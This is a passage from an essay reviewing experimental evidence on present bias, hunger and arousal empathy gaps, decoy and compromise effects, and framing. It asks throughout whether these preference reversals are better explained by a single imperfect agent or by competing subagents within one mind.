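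Complexity doesn't explain away the student's reversal over her film. Enke and colleagues found that one way of measuring present bias avoids the problem: moving both dates back by the same amount and seeing whether the choice changes. The gap between the dates stays the same, so the calculation gets no harder. Her reversal is of this kind. The gym members' β of 0.55 doesn't come from the hyperbolic curve either, because Carrera and colleagues estimated it from how often people went, how often they expected to go and what they would pay to go more. Although complexity can explain why people misprice a delayed payment, it can't explain why they would rather the restaurant had no cake.

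### Is anyone bargaining?

So far, noisy valuation accounts for most of the hyperbolic curve and many of the gym contracts, a discount function accounts for the student's reversal, and a cost of self-control accounts for paying to avoid cake. In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory, by contrast, the selves bargain with one another.

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, objects that nothing in Fudenberg and Levine's model seems to stop the doer from taking control. Ainslie's own model has no permanent planner. Its selves are a person's successive states of motivation, which share some goals, such as staying sober in the long run, but not others, such as getting drunk tonight. The selves are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody does. A later self can't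 punish an earlier one, which no longer exists. Instead, the selves cooperate because they expect later selves to cooperate too. If a drinker gives in tonight, she'll stop believing that she will stay sober, and tomorrow she'll have less reason to try.

This works only if a series of future rewards can outweigh one temptation. Ainslie discounts a reward A at a delay D to A/(1 + kD), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the delay grows. With k = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten days away is worth 1.0 today, and four such rewards at ten-day intervals are worth 2.15. If value instead fell by a constant fraction each day, reaching the same 1.0 at ten days, the four would be worth only 1.11.

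Experiments confirm that people are more patient when they choose a series all at once. Kirby and Guastello (2001) gave students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one. Many more students chose the larger sums when the first choice settled all five, and the result was the same with pizza. But this effect doesn't require bargaining. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) also found it in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water. The student whose β is 0.55 would show it too. If she must decide tonight about two pairs of outings, two weeks apart, the films are worth 10 + 5.4 = 15.4 and the concerts 8.2 + 8.0 = 16.2, so she chooses the concerts. Ainslie grants that the quasi-hyperbolic formula can give this result, but only for someone who already discounts the future slowly.

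A third group in Kirby and Guastello's experiment provides better evidence. These students could still choose each time, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones. They were more patient than students who were told nothing, but less patient than those who had to choose for all five occasions at once. In a later experiment, smokers also became more patient after a similar suggestion. The suggestion changed neither the rewards nor the dates, so a discount function alone can't explain its effect.

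Ainslie supports the theory with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she'll smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she may as well smoke. The same is true if the angel says she'll never smoke again after today. Abstaining seems worth the effort only if today's choice might affect later ones, and Ainslie argues that it does so by setting a precedent. This would also explain why people find it easier to give up cigarettes than to diet. "No cigarettes" is a clear rule, but a dieter has to eat something and can always argue that this biscuit doesn't count.

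The smoker in the angel example has to consider her future choices, but she doesn't have to bargain with her future selves. A single person who is unsure of her willpower would also treat today's cigarette as evidence of how much she has, and would also give up more easily after a lapse. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* explains why it is so hard to test which account is right. Expectations and choices influence each other within one person's mind, so researchers have mostly had to study them separately.

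The idea that a person's selves really negotiate is now found mainly in informal advice. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* suggests that Maud, who can't get up at six, offer her morning self a hot shower or one lie-in a week. A commenter replied that selves who could be trained by such rewards and punishments would have to be really stupid, and that it was more likely that one person was following a list of rules. The experiments on delay fit the commenter's explanation at least as well as they fit negotiation. They show that people's preferences depend on the date, that resisting temptation takes effort, and that people predict what they'll do next from their own behaviour, none of which has so far required more than one self to explain.

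## Hunger, craving and arousal: preferences that switch with bodily state

The student who chose the film over the concert changed her mind because the date came closer. People also change their minds when their bodily state changes, such as when they get hungry, run short of a drug or become sexually aroused. These cases suit subagent models because a researcher can often tell which part should be in charge without looking at the choice. For example, a researcher can easily find out when somebody last ate before offering them crisps.

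The main finding is that people in a "cold" state, such as being full, mispredict what they will want in a "hot" state, such as hunger, and vice versa. The economist George Loewenstein named this the hot-cold empathy gap. For example, after a huge dinner people say they'll skip breakfast, but they eat their usual breakfast the next morning.

The idea of an empathy gap combines two claims, that preferences change with bodily state and that people fail to foresee the change. The first can be true without the second. Someone who packs a large lunch straight after breakfast, because she knows she'll be hungry by noon, has changing preferences but no empathy gap.

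### A snack for next week

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested both claims on 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack, from fruit, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, to be delivered a week later. Some people were hungry when they chose and others had just had lunch. Delivery was promised either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, which made four groups of 50. The researchers returned at the promised time and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the first choice.

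| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrives | Unhealthy snack, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People choosing snacks for the following week picked unhealthy ones about 33 percentage points more often if they were going to be hungry then than if they were going to be full. They apparently knew that hunger would change their tastes. But their choices also showed an empathy gap, because people who were hungry while choosing picked unhealthy snacks about 19 points more often, even though their current hunger had nothing to do with the following week.

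The last column shows that everyone moved towards unhealthy snacks when they could eat them at once, even the people who were equally hungry both times. Read and van Leeuwen don't count this as an empathy gap, because people who are hungry when they choose for another hungry afternoon can go by how they feel now. They attribute it to present bias, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette.

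The experiment varied hunger only through the time of day, so late-afternoon tiredness may have contributed to the result. A later experiment, *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, varied people's hunger directly and asked them to bid for food. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The effect of present hunger on choices for later therefore seems reliable and about equally strong in both directions.

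### Craving and arousal

The gap may be larger for drugs. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues on 13 people taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, under supervision. Over eight weeks they made real choices between cash and an extra dose, which they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 just before a regular dose, when they were craving, but at $35 just after one. The extra dose and the delay were the same in both cases, so the $25 drop is a failure of foresight and not merely a change of taste. With 13 participants, though, the exact figures could easily have been different.

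The best-known study of arousal provides less evidence about foresight. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, studied 35 male students at Berkeley, 24 of whom answered the same questions both when sexually aroused and when not. Answers ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history, the men averaged 88 when not aroused and 69 when aroused. Asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, they averaged 20 when not aroused and 45 when aroused. But Ariely and Loewenstein did not observe what the men actually did, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which answers better predicted it.

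Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, also point out that the aroused men had a harder task because they had to switch between photographs, a scale for their arousal and the questions, while the others only had the questions. If some of the aroused men stopped paying attention and answered at random, their average answers would move towards the middle of the answer scale. The averages on the items that arousal was supposed to raise fit this explanation well, at 36 without arousal and 53 with it.

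Imhoff and Schmidt therefore ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 students, in which men and women listened to either erotic or neutral stories. Arousal raised the students' stated willingness to do risky or unusual sexual things by between 0.48 and 0.94 standard deviations, depending on the experiment and the sex of the students. It had no effect on their answers about nonsexual behaviour that people usually hold back for fear of what others think, although random answering should have affected those answers too. These figures leave out 16 students in the first experiment and 19 in the second whose reported arousal didn't match the story they had heard. Including them weakens the effect, which is then no longer statistically significant in the second experiment.

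*Love on the Brain*, a thesis that compared arousal with anger and amusement, also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the 2006 study. Crosby et al. (2021) cite further studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. So arousal seems to change what people say they would do, though probably by less than the original figures suggest. It is still uncertain whether people fail to foresee this change, because these studies mostly measured stated intentions.

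### One function or several parts

On the subagent reading, a bodily state activates a part with its own goals. In Sotala's model, for instance, the hunger system bids for food and suppresses its competitors. Brendl, Markman and Messner (2003) argue that activating one need makes unrelated objects less valuable, so that a hungry person cares less about shampoo, and that people seem unaware of this. This effect gives the subagent reading some support, because a part that only wanted food would not care about shampoo.

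But a bodily state often affects more choices than one part's goals would explain. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hungry people were less willing to wait even for rewards they couldn't eat. Crosby et al. describe an experiment in which aroused men and women took more risks at blackjack, though a part devoted to sex would have no obvious reason to influence how they played. Imhoff and Schmidt found no such spread to nonsexual behaviour, so the evidence is mixed.

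The single-agent reading uses state-dependent utility, in which an option's value depends partly on the person's state. Economists write it u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes and s is their state. Suppose a packet of crisps is worth 10 to a woman when she's hungry and 2 when she's full, and an apple is worth 5 either way. She'll choose the crisps when she's hungry and the apple when she's full, though her utility function stays the same.

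Two parts would produce the same choices if one ranked crisps first and took charge when she was hungry, while the other ranked apples first and took charge when she was full. We can always translate between the two descriptions. Given one part for each state, we can define u(c, s) as the score that the part in charge in state s gives to c. So we can't determine which description is right from reversals between hunger and fullness, however large or reliable they are.

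A utility function of this kind doesn't explain why people mispredict their own tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, add a simple error. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. If the person is now in state s′ and will be in state s, the value they predict is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

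The number α runs from 0, for someone who predicts perfectly, to 1, for someone who expects to keep wanting what they want now. Suppose the woman's α is 0.4, and she is hungry while shopping for a snack to eat after dinner, when she'll be full. She predicts that the crisps will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. That is slightly more than the apple's 5, so she buys the crisps, and after dinner she wishes she had bought the apple.

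The snack experiment gives a rough estimate of α. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of the two groups whose state stayed the same as people's true tastes, which gives 78% for hungry people and 26% for full ones. Applying the formula gives an α of (42 − 26)/(78 − 26) = 0.31 for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full, and (78 − 56)/(78 − 26) = 0.42 for full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry. In the buprenorphine experiment, α was also 0.42 if an extra dose was worth nothing to people who had just taken one, and higher if it was worth something.

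These figures are a problem for the simplest subagent model, in which the part in charge picks whatever it likes best. In that model, α would equal 1, and hungry people would have chosen unhealthy snacks 78% of the time whether or not they expected to be full. When they expected to be full, they did so only 42% of the time. A more flexible subagent model can fit these figures because the projection bias formula is itself a weighted sum. We can read it as a future self with a weight of 0.6 and a present self with a weight of 0.4, and no choice of snack could show that this reading is wrong.

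People make the same error when they predict other people's tastes, even with no bodily state involved. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people given a mug asked an average of $6.37 for it, while people without one offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, which correspond to an α of 0.46 and 0.44. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, found that people predicting how much more of a tedious task others would do projected their own current tastes onto them. If we misjudge other people in the same way as our future selves, the error probably comes from how we imagine tastes we don't currently have, which doesn't require a divided mind.

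### What would favour parts?

If a part steps aside and later takes charge again, its preferences should come back unchanged. Some evidence supports this. Twelve of the men in Ariely and Loewenstein's study answered the questions three times, aroused only the second time, and their first and third sets of answers were statistically indistinguishable. Relapse into addiction looks similar. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* notes that people who return to their old surroundings after rehab are more likely to feel cravings and start using again.

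State-dependent utility predicts this too, because the same state gives the same values. Intermediate states would be more informative. A half-hungry woman with one smooth utility function might value the crisps at about 6. If two parts took turns, she would value them at 10 on some occasions and 2 on others, and rarely at 6. Parts that pooled their bids could also value them at 6, so this would test only the version in which one part is in control at a time.

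Parts might also act against each other. Someone with projection bias as Loewenstein and colleagues define it would never pay to restrict her later choices, because she doesn't expect her tastes to differ from her prediction. They also mention "sophisticated" shoppers, who avoid the supermarket when hungry. A single person would do this if she knew that hunger makes her buy food she won't enjoy, even though it looks like a sated self outwitting a hungry one. It would be stranger, and better evidence for parts, if a hungry person paid to stop her sated self from giving the food away.

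In the snack experiment, some people chose chocolate or crisps while hungry and received the snack when they were full. They could then freely swap it for fruit, so a health-conscious part that had been waiting for its turn could have overruled the earlier choice. None of them swapped. Projection bias would also predict a few swaps, so the appeal of a snack they could eat immediately may have hidden any conflict.

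The remaining sign of separate parts would be knowledge that a person has in one state and doesn't use in another. The men in Ariely and Loewenstein's study were about as sure when aroused as when they weren't that withdrawal can still lead to pregnancy (92 out of 100 both times) and that a good friend can pass on an infection (89 and 86). Yet they were less willing to use a condom when aroused. Because they still gave the right answers when asked, they hadn't lost access to what they knew. They may have cared more about sex and less about the risk, which would explain the change without an aroused part that ignored what a calmer part knew.

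They may also have stopped thinking about the risk, which would make this a case of bounded rationality. *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes*, a paper on how aroused men misread flirting, suggests that they attend to cues that fit their state instead of weighing all the information. *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues* reports two attempts to replicate a similar finding about hunger, neither of which found that food images caught hungry people's attention more.

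The buprenorphine patients are a better example of people failing to use what they know. They alternated between craving and relief for eight weeks, and must have known craving well before that, but they still undervalued the extra dose whenever they had just taken one. A single agent who learned from experience should have noticed the pattern, while parts with separate memories might never notice it. However, people can sometimes correct this sort of error by thinking about it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which healthy people predicted a low quality of life for patients with serious illnesses, but came closer to patients' own reports after researchers prompted them to consider what they already knew about how people adapt.

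## Adding a third option: decoy, compromise and similarity effects

A third option can change someone's choice between two others even when the date and the person's bodily state stay the same. For example, the shopper bought the £40 toaster only because a £90 one was beside it. A subagent model can explain this easily, since two parts may be deadlocked over the first two options until the third option helps them settle. But several models of a single agent who compares options imperfectly can explain it easily too.

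### Three beers to add

Suppose a shop sells two beers. The cheap one costs $1.80 for a six-pack and is rated 50 out of 100 for quality. The fine one costs $2.60 and is rated 70. Half the customers buy each. Then the shop adds a third beer.

| Effect | Third beer | What happens | Principle it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $2.20, quality 40 | More people buy the cheap beer | Regularity |
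| Compromise | $1.00, quality 30 | The cheap beer, now in the middle, outsells both others | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Similarity | $1.76, quality 49 | The new beer takes its customers mainly from the cheap one | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

Regularity is the principle that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. The $2.20 beer is a decoy. It is worse than the cheap beer in both respects, though it still costs less than the fine one. Hardly anyone buys it, yet the cheap beer sells better. Random errors can't explain this, as Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, shows in one line:

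P(U_A > U_B and U_A > U_C) ≤ P(U_A > U_B)

Here U is an option's value plus its error. To win among three options, A must beat both B and C, which can't be more likely than beating B alone. Unless the decoy changes how often each part is in charge, parts that take turns can't explain the attraction effect either, for the same reason they couldn't explain why adding the Aiwa player made more people wait.

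Turn-taking predicts the similarity effect. If a thrifty part is in charge half the time, it will split its purchases between the cheap beer and the near copy, so each gets 25% and the fine beer gets 50%. The logistic noise model predicts a third for each, because in that model the copy takes purchases equally from both original beers.

The compromise effect is harder for turn-taking to explain. Suppose the middle beer ties with each of the others in pairs, and no part ranks it last. Then the part in charge must rank the $1.00 beer first half the time and the fine beer first the other half, so nobody would choose the middle beer from all three. Taking turns can produce the effect only if some parts prefer both extremes to the middle. If the middle beer's share rises above its share in the pair, the effect also violates regularity.

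### A nine-point gain

The beers in the attraction example come from *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), which first demonstrated the effect. In the study, 153 business students made choices about cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each choice included a target and a competitor that was better in one respect and worse in another. Some choices also included a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor.

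Huber and colleagues compared groups of students who saw different sets of options. They found that adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and that the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. The increase was 13 points for decoys that were even worse than the target on the target's weak attribute, but only 4 points for decoys that matched the target on that attribute and fell between the target and the competitor on the target's strong one.

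The effect within individuals was much smaller. Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the choices again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. In 109 cases, a student chose the target in one session and the competitor in the other. Students chose the target with the decoy present in 69 of these cases and without it in 40. If ordinary inconsistency produces equal numbers of switches in each direction, the decoy explains about 29 of the 552 choices. Huber and colleagues suspect that students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some of the effect. Even so, a good model has to explain why a decoy doesn't change most choices.

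### Two selves who bargain

De Clippel and Eliaz explain the attraction and compromise effects as a bargain between two selves. Each self gives an option a score equal to the number of options on the menu that it ranks lower. The person then chooses the option whose worse score is highest:

choice from S = the x in S with the largest min(s₁(x), s₂(x))

Call the selves Thrift, who ranks the beers by price, and Taste, who ranks them by quality. With two beers on the shelf, each beer scores 1 from one self and 0 from the other, so they tie. The decoy breaks the tie:

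| | Thrift's score | Taste's score | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap beer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine beer | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Decoy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The selves act as if they first looked for a beer that both rank first and, finding none, looked for one that both rank in their top two. They would also reach an option this rule selects if they took turns proposing options and removed each rejected one from the menu.

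The rule also produces the compromise effect. With the $1.00 beer on the shelf, the cheap beer scores 1 from each self, while each of the other beers scores 2 from one self and 0 from the other. The cheap beer wins because its lower score is 1 and theirs is 0. If the scores were added instead, every beer would total 2 and there would be no compromise effect. Adding would still produce a decoy effect, with totals of 3 for the cheap beer, 2 for the fine one and 1 for the decoy. Huber and colleagues had already suggested that a shopper might count how many comparisons each option wins, attribute by attribute, which gives the same totals. The decoy effect alone is therefore not evidence of bargaining, since one person counting wins this way would also show it.

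Unlike a model with unlimited selves, this one can be proved wrong. If someone firmly chooses one beer over another, the model implies that both selves prefer it, so adding a third beer can't make her switch to the other. A decoy can change her choice only when the first two beers are tied. An experimenter could test this by first having each person choose between the two beers many times.

The similarity effect counts against the model. The selves consider only the order of the options, so they treat the near copy at $1.76 just like the distant beer at $1.00. In both cases the cheap beer comes second for both selves and should win outright, but people divide their purchases between it and the copy. De Clippel and Eliaz concede in a footnote that an option much closer to one extreme may be a poor compromise. The model also implies that two options will tie whenever each is better on one attribute,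 yet 76% of Huber and colleagues' students preferred one of the two films when there was no decoy. Giving one self more influence might correct this prediction, but not the one about the near copy.

### Attention that moves between attributes

Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, set out to explain all three effects with one process. It works as follows:

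1. At each moment, the person attends to one attribute, such as price, and a moment later may switch to another.
2. Each option gains or loses according to how it compares, on that attribute, with the average of the others.
3. These gains and losses add up over time. In the main simulations, 94% of each running total carries over to the next step.
4. The options inhibit one another, meaning that a high total for one pushes the others down. Similar options do this much more strongly than dissimilar ones.
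5. The person chooses the option with the highest total at a deadline, or the first to reach a threshold.

Suppose the cheap beer rates 3 for price and 1 for quality, the fine beer 1 and 3, and the decoy 2 and 0. The second step then gives:

| Attention on | Cheap beer | Fine beer | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Quality | −0.5 | +2.5 | −2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

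If the person attends equally to both attributes, the cheap and fine beers gain equally, and the decoy's total falls below zero. A negative total raises the other options' totals instead of lowering them. With inhibition of 0.025 between similar options and 0.001 between dissimilar ones, a decoy at −10 adds 0.25 to the cheap beer at each step and only 0.01 to the fine one. In a simulation by Roe and colleagues with two cars and a somewhat closer decoy, this raised the target car's share of choices from 50% to 69%.

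Shifts in attention explain the similarity effect. The cheap beer and its near copy both become more attractive when a shopper thinks about price and less attractive when she thinks about quality. They therefore split the choices she makes when thinking about price, while the fine beer gets all the choices she makes when thinking about quality.

The compromise effect also depends on inhibition. The middle option is similar to both extremes, so its total tends to rise when theirs fall. When it is ahead of one extreme, it is usually ahead of the other too. In one simulation where the options tied in every pairwise choice, the middle option won 48% of the three-way choices and the extremes won 27% and 25%.

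Later models also accumulate comparisons but explain the effects differently. In the leaky competing accumulator, named for the way earlier gains gradually leak away, disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size. The fine beer costs more than both the cheap beer and the decoy, while the cheap beer is worse only than the fine one, on quality. Adding the decoy therefore counts against the fine beer more than the cheap one. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) note that with some settings this model approximates the same computations as earlier accumulator models, including the original two-option version of decision field theory, so it may not always be possible to tell them apart from choices alone.

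The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator has no inhibition. Each option races towards a threshold independently, at a speed that depends on its comparisons with the others, and comparisons between similar values get more attention. Its equations are simple enough that researchers could fit it directly to data, whereas they had tested the other two models mainly by checking whether simulations produced effects in the right direction.

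### Is an attribute a subagent?

In decision field theory, a person's attention shifts between price and quality. Each attribute favours a different beer, and the person's preference moves toward the one favoured by the attribute they are attending to. The attributes are a little like parts of the mind taking turns, except that neither makes decisions. The model adds their contributions to a single set of totals, and if attention stays fixed and the options don't inhibit one another, it reduces to an ordinary weighted sum.

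Roe and colleagues found that removing only the inhibition eliminates the decoy and compromise effects and strengthens the similarity effect. Switching attention therefore explains only the similarity effect, which turn-taking could already explain. The other two effects come from interactions between the beers, which are options rather than subagents.

An attribute such as price doesn't meet Sotala's definition of an agent, which a thermostat can meet, because it supplies a standard of value but can't act on it. The model also has no way for price and quality to trade concessions, as the career and family parts might over the job abroad. Calling price a subagent therefore predicts nothing more than saying "she was thinking about the price" does.

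### Time, eyes and pictures

In an experiment by Pettibone, people saw three options for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before choosing, and the attraction and compromise effects were smaller when they had less time. Decision field theory predicts this, because the totals need time to build up and inhibit one another. Bargaining selves might need time too, so the result doesn't favor either account. But it counts against the idea that an impulsive part is swayed by the decoy while a careful part would ignore it, since haste should then make the effects larger.

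Noguchi and Stewart (2014) tracked participants' eyes during similar choices and found that the participants repeatedly compared two options on one attribute. This pattern fits the rival accumulators, which compare options in pairs, slightly better than it fits a model that compares each option with the average of the rest. It also resembles the feature-by-feature comparison that seems to produce cycles.

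If the decoy effect depends on such comparisons, it should weaken when they are hard to make. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested this in 38 studies. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Adding a 28% chance of $30 raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When other participants saw the same chances as shaded parts of a disc, adding the decoy moved the share only from 34% to 35%. Results were similar for televisions. When picture quality was given as a numerical rating, a decoy raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57%. With sample images instead of ratings, the share fell from 53% to 35%, but this drop was not quite significant and a much larger follow-up did not reproduce it.

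Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that described the options only with numbers. They found none in the 27 studies in which people could taste, touch or see at least one of the relevant qualities, or had only a verbal description. Some decoys seemed to reduce the share of people choosing the option they were meant to promote. When people tasted a diluted grape drink alongside the normal cherry and grape ones, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though this could be chance. The only significant fall was for a bottled water, from 70% to 52%, after the researchers added another called Duck Fart Spring Water.

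Yang and Lynn (2014) also found the attraction effect hard to reproduce. In *When the Good Looks Bad* (2018), Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling reported that when people judged shapes, a decoy could help or hurt the option it resembled, depending partly on how the experimenters displayed the shapes.

Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that nobody should expect the effect when other considerations matter more or when people are unlikely to notice that the decoy is inferior. He added that well-designed studies often find it, particularly when price is one of the attributes. His reply may explain some of the failures, such as those with films or flavours about which people already had strong opinions. It doesn't explain the failures with gambles, because in the two experiments that compared figures with discs, only one of the 324 people who saw a decoy with discs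 chose it, so they evidently noticed that it was worse. Nor can a missing price explain the failure with televisions, since price was one of their attributes.

These results are hard to explain with bargaining subagents. A subagent that wants the safest gamble ranks a 73% chance above a 28% chance whether the chances are shown as figures or on a disc, and one that wants the largest prize ranks $33 above $30 in both formats. Their scores don't change, so the decoy should work equally well in both formats.

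### An agent who learns from the menu

Perhaps the people who follow the decoy are choosing well. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, start from a person who knows nothing about three options except that B is better than D. If the three values come from the same distribution, there are six equally likely orders, and three of them have B above D:

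- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B is better than A in two of the three possible rankings, so the person should choose B, with a 2/3 chance of being right, compared with 1/2 without D. The decoy helps because beating D is evidence that B is good. The diner who sees sea urchin on a menu and infers that the fish will be good also learns from an extra option, but here the evidence comes from comparing the options themselves.

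Howes and colleagues' full model chooses between gambles using an estimate of each gamble's average winnings, which contains random error, and simple comparisons, such as which gamble has the larger prize. It combines the two as well as possible, given the kinds of gamble that usually come up, and picks the gamble with the highest expected winnings. In simulations it won more than a model that used only the estimates. It produces all three effects, but the attraction effect disappears when the estimates contain no error.

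Howes and colleagues tested the model on an experiment by Wedell. People chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth almost the same on average. The decoy was a 78% chance of $10 in one version and a 62% chance of $13 in the other. In about 20% of such pairs of choices, people switched with the decoy, each time choosing the gamble that had both a higher chance of winning and a larger prize than the decoy. After the researchers adjusted three of the model's settings to fit the data, it matched the observed rates to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also reproduced the finding that a control decoy with a smaller prize than both main gambles had no effect. When they fitted the model only to the rate at which people switched against the decoy, it still predicted the right pattern, but with larger effects than people show.

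This explanation depends on error as much as a noise model does, but here the person knows her estimates are unreliable and uses the menu to correct them. Natenzon's inequality does not constrain this explanation, because adding the decoy changes what she believes about the other two options.

The model can explain why decoys fail when people taste the drinks. Someone who has just tried both knows which she likes and has little to learn from a third. The disc result is harder for it to explain, since working out what a gamble is worth is no easier from a shaded area than from a percentage. Howes and colleagues would have to say that people compare shaded areas less reliably than percentages, but almost nobody chose the decoy, which suggests that people could tell it was worse.

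Researchers have found context effects in birds, bees and even amoeba-like organisms, which have no brain. The causes may differ between species, but it seems implausible that an amoeba-like organism has separate subagents, one thrifty and one picky.

### Which data could decide?

One test uses a "phantom" decoy, which is better than one of the main options but unavailable. Howes and colleagues predict that it will hurt the option it beats, for the same reason that an ordinary decoy helps. With two bargaining selves, the phantom should have no effect, because the two available options still tie even if the selves count it in their scores. Soltani and colleagues showed people three gambles for eight seconds and then removed one, and the phantom hurt the gamble it beat. But in choices between products such as computers, Pettibone and Wedell mostly found that the phantom helped the option it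 beat, which neither model predicts.

Scarpi and Pizzi found that a phantom helped when people knew in advance that it was unavailable and hurt when they learned this only after trying to choose it. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't easily distinguish these situations, because it has no sequence of steps. *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on their result with a model of sequential decisions under partial information, which might be able to distinguish them.

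A more direct test would change where people think the decoy came from. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* explains that the rational argument treats all the options as samples from a common environment. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin in front of the participants to pick one of the two gambles, then makes the decoy by taking a few dollars off that gamble's prize. The chosen gamble was bound to beat the decoy, so the chance that it is the better of the two goes back to 1/2. Someone who uses the menu as evidence should now ignore the decoy, provided she understands the procedure. Selves who bargain by rank and a person whose attention moves between attributes should both respond to the decoy as before. Repeating the test with discs would help to separate these last two, since the selves' rankings are the same in either format, while attention may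 differ.

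## Two descriptions of one outcome: the framing of lives saved and lost

The shopper who bought the "90% lean" mince and left the "10% fat" was swayed by a change of wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A sensible shopper might learn something from a decoy, because it changes the available options, but a change of wording seems to offer nothing to learn.

A subagent model explains the label's effect by supposing that each wording activates a different part of the shopper, perhaps one that wants healthy food and one that fears fat. But the shopper may instead be a single agent who takes the label as a hint about how the mince compares with other mince, or who thinks only about what the label mentions.

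### Six hundred lives

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described by how many people would be saved, and another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described by how many would die.

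| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

The certain programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead in both versions, but the share of students who gambled rose from 28% to 78%. A noise model can't explain this, because the same ranking and error rate would give the same percentages in both groups.

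Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, prospect theory, needs only one agent. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life matters less than the one before. If the value of a number of lives is its square root, saving 200 for certain is worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3 = 8.2, so people choose the certain option. In the other version, 400 certain deaths count as −20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so people gamble. The wording changes the reference point but not the person's values.

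The effect is reliable. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page from a group that promotes reproducible research, describes a replication in which 36 laboratories tested more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half as large as in the original study.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a change of wording can give people information. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers usually have a reason for their choice of words, so two descriptions can easily be logically equivalent without being information equivalent.

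*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on how speakers choose between descriptions of the same outcome. When a four-ounce cup holds two ounces of water, people are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full than if it used to be empty. In another experiment, people read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to report the number of successful projects, rather than failed ones, if the team was impressive. A manager who hears that 30 projects out of 50 succeeded therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears that 20 failed. In an earlier experiment, people playing managers gave a team more money when they were told about its 30 successes than when they were told about its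 20 failures.

Patients can be wrong to ignore whether a doctor quotes a survival rate or a death rate, because the choice can carry information about the treatment. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and otherwise quote the death rate. A patient who hears that 85% survive should put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67%. One who hears that 15% die should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%.

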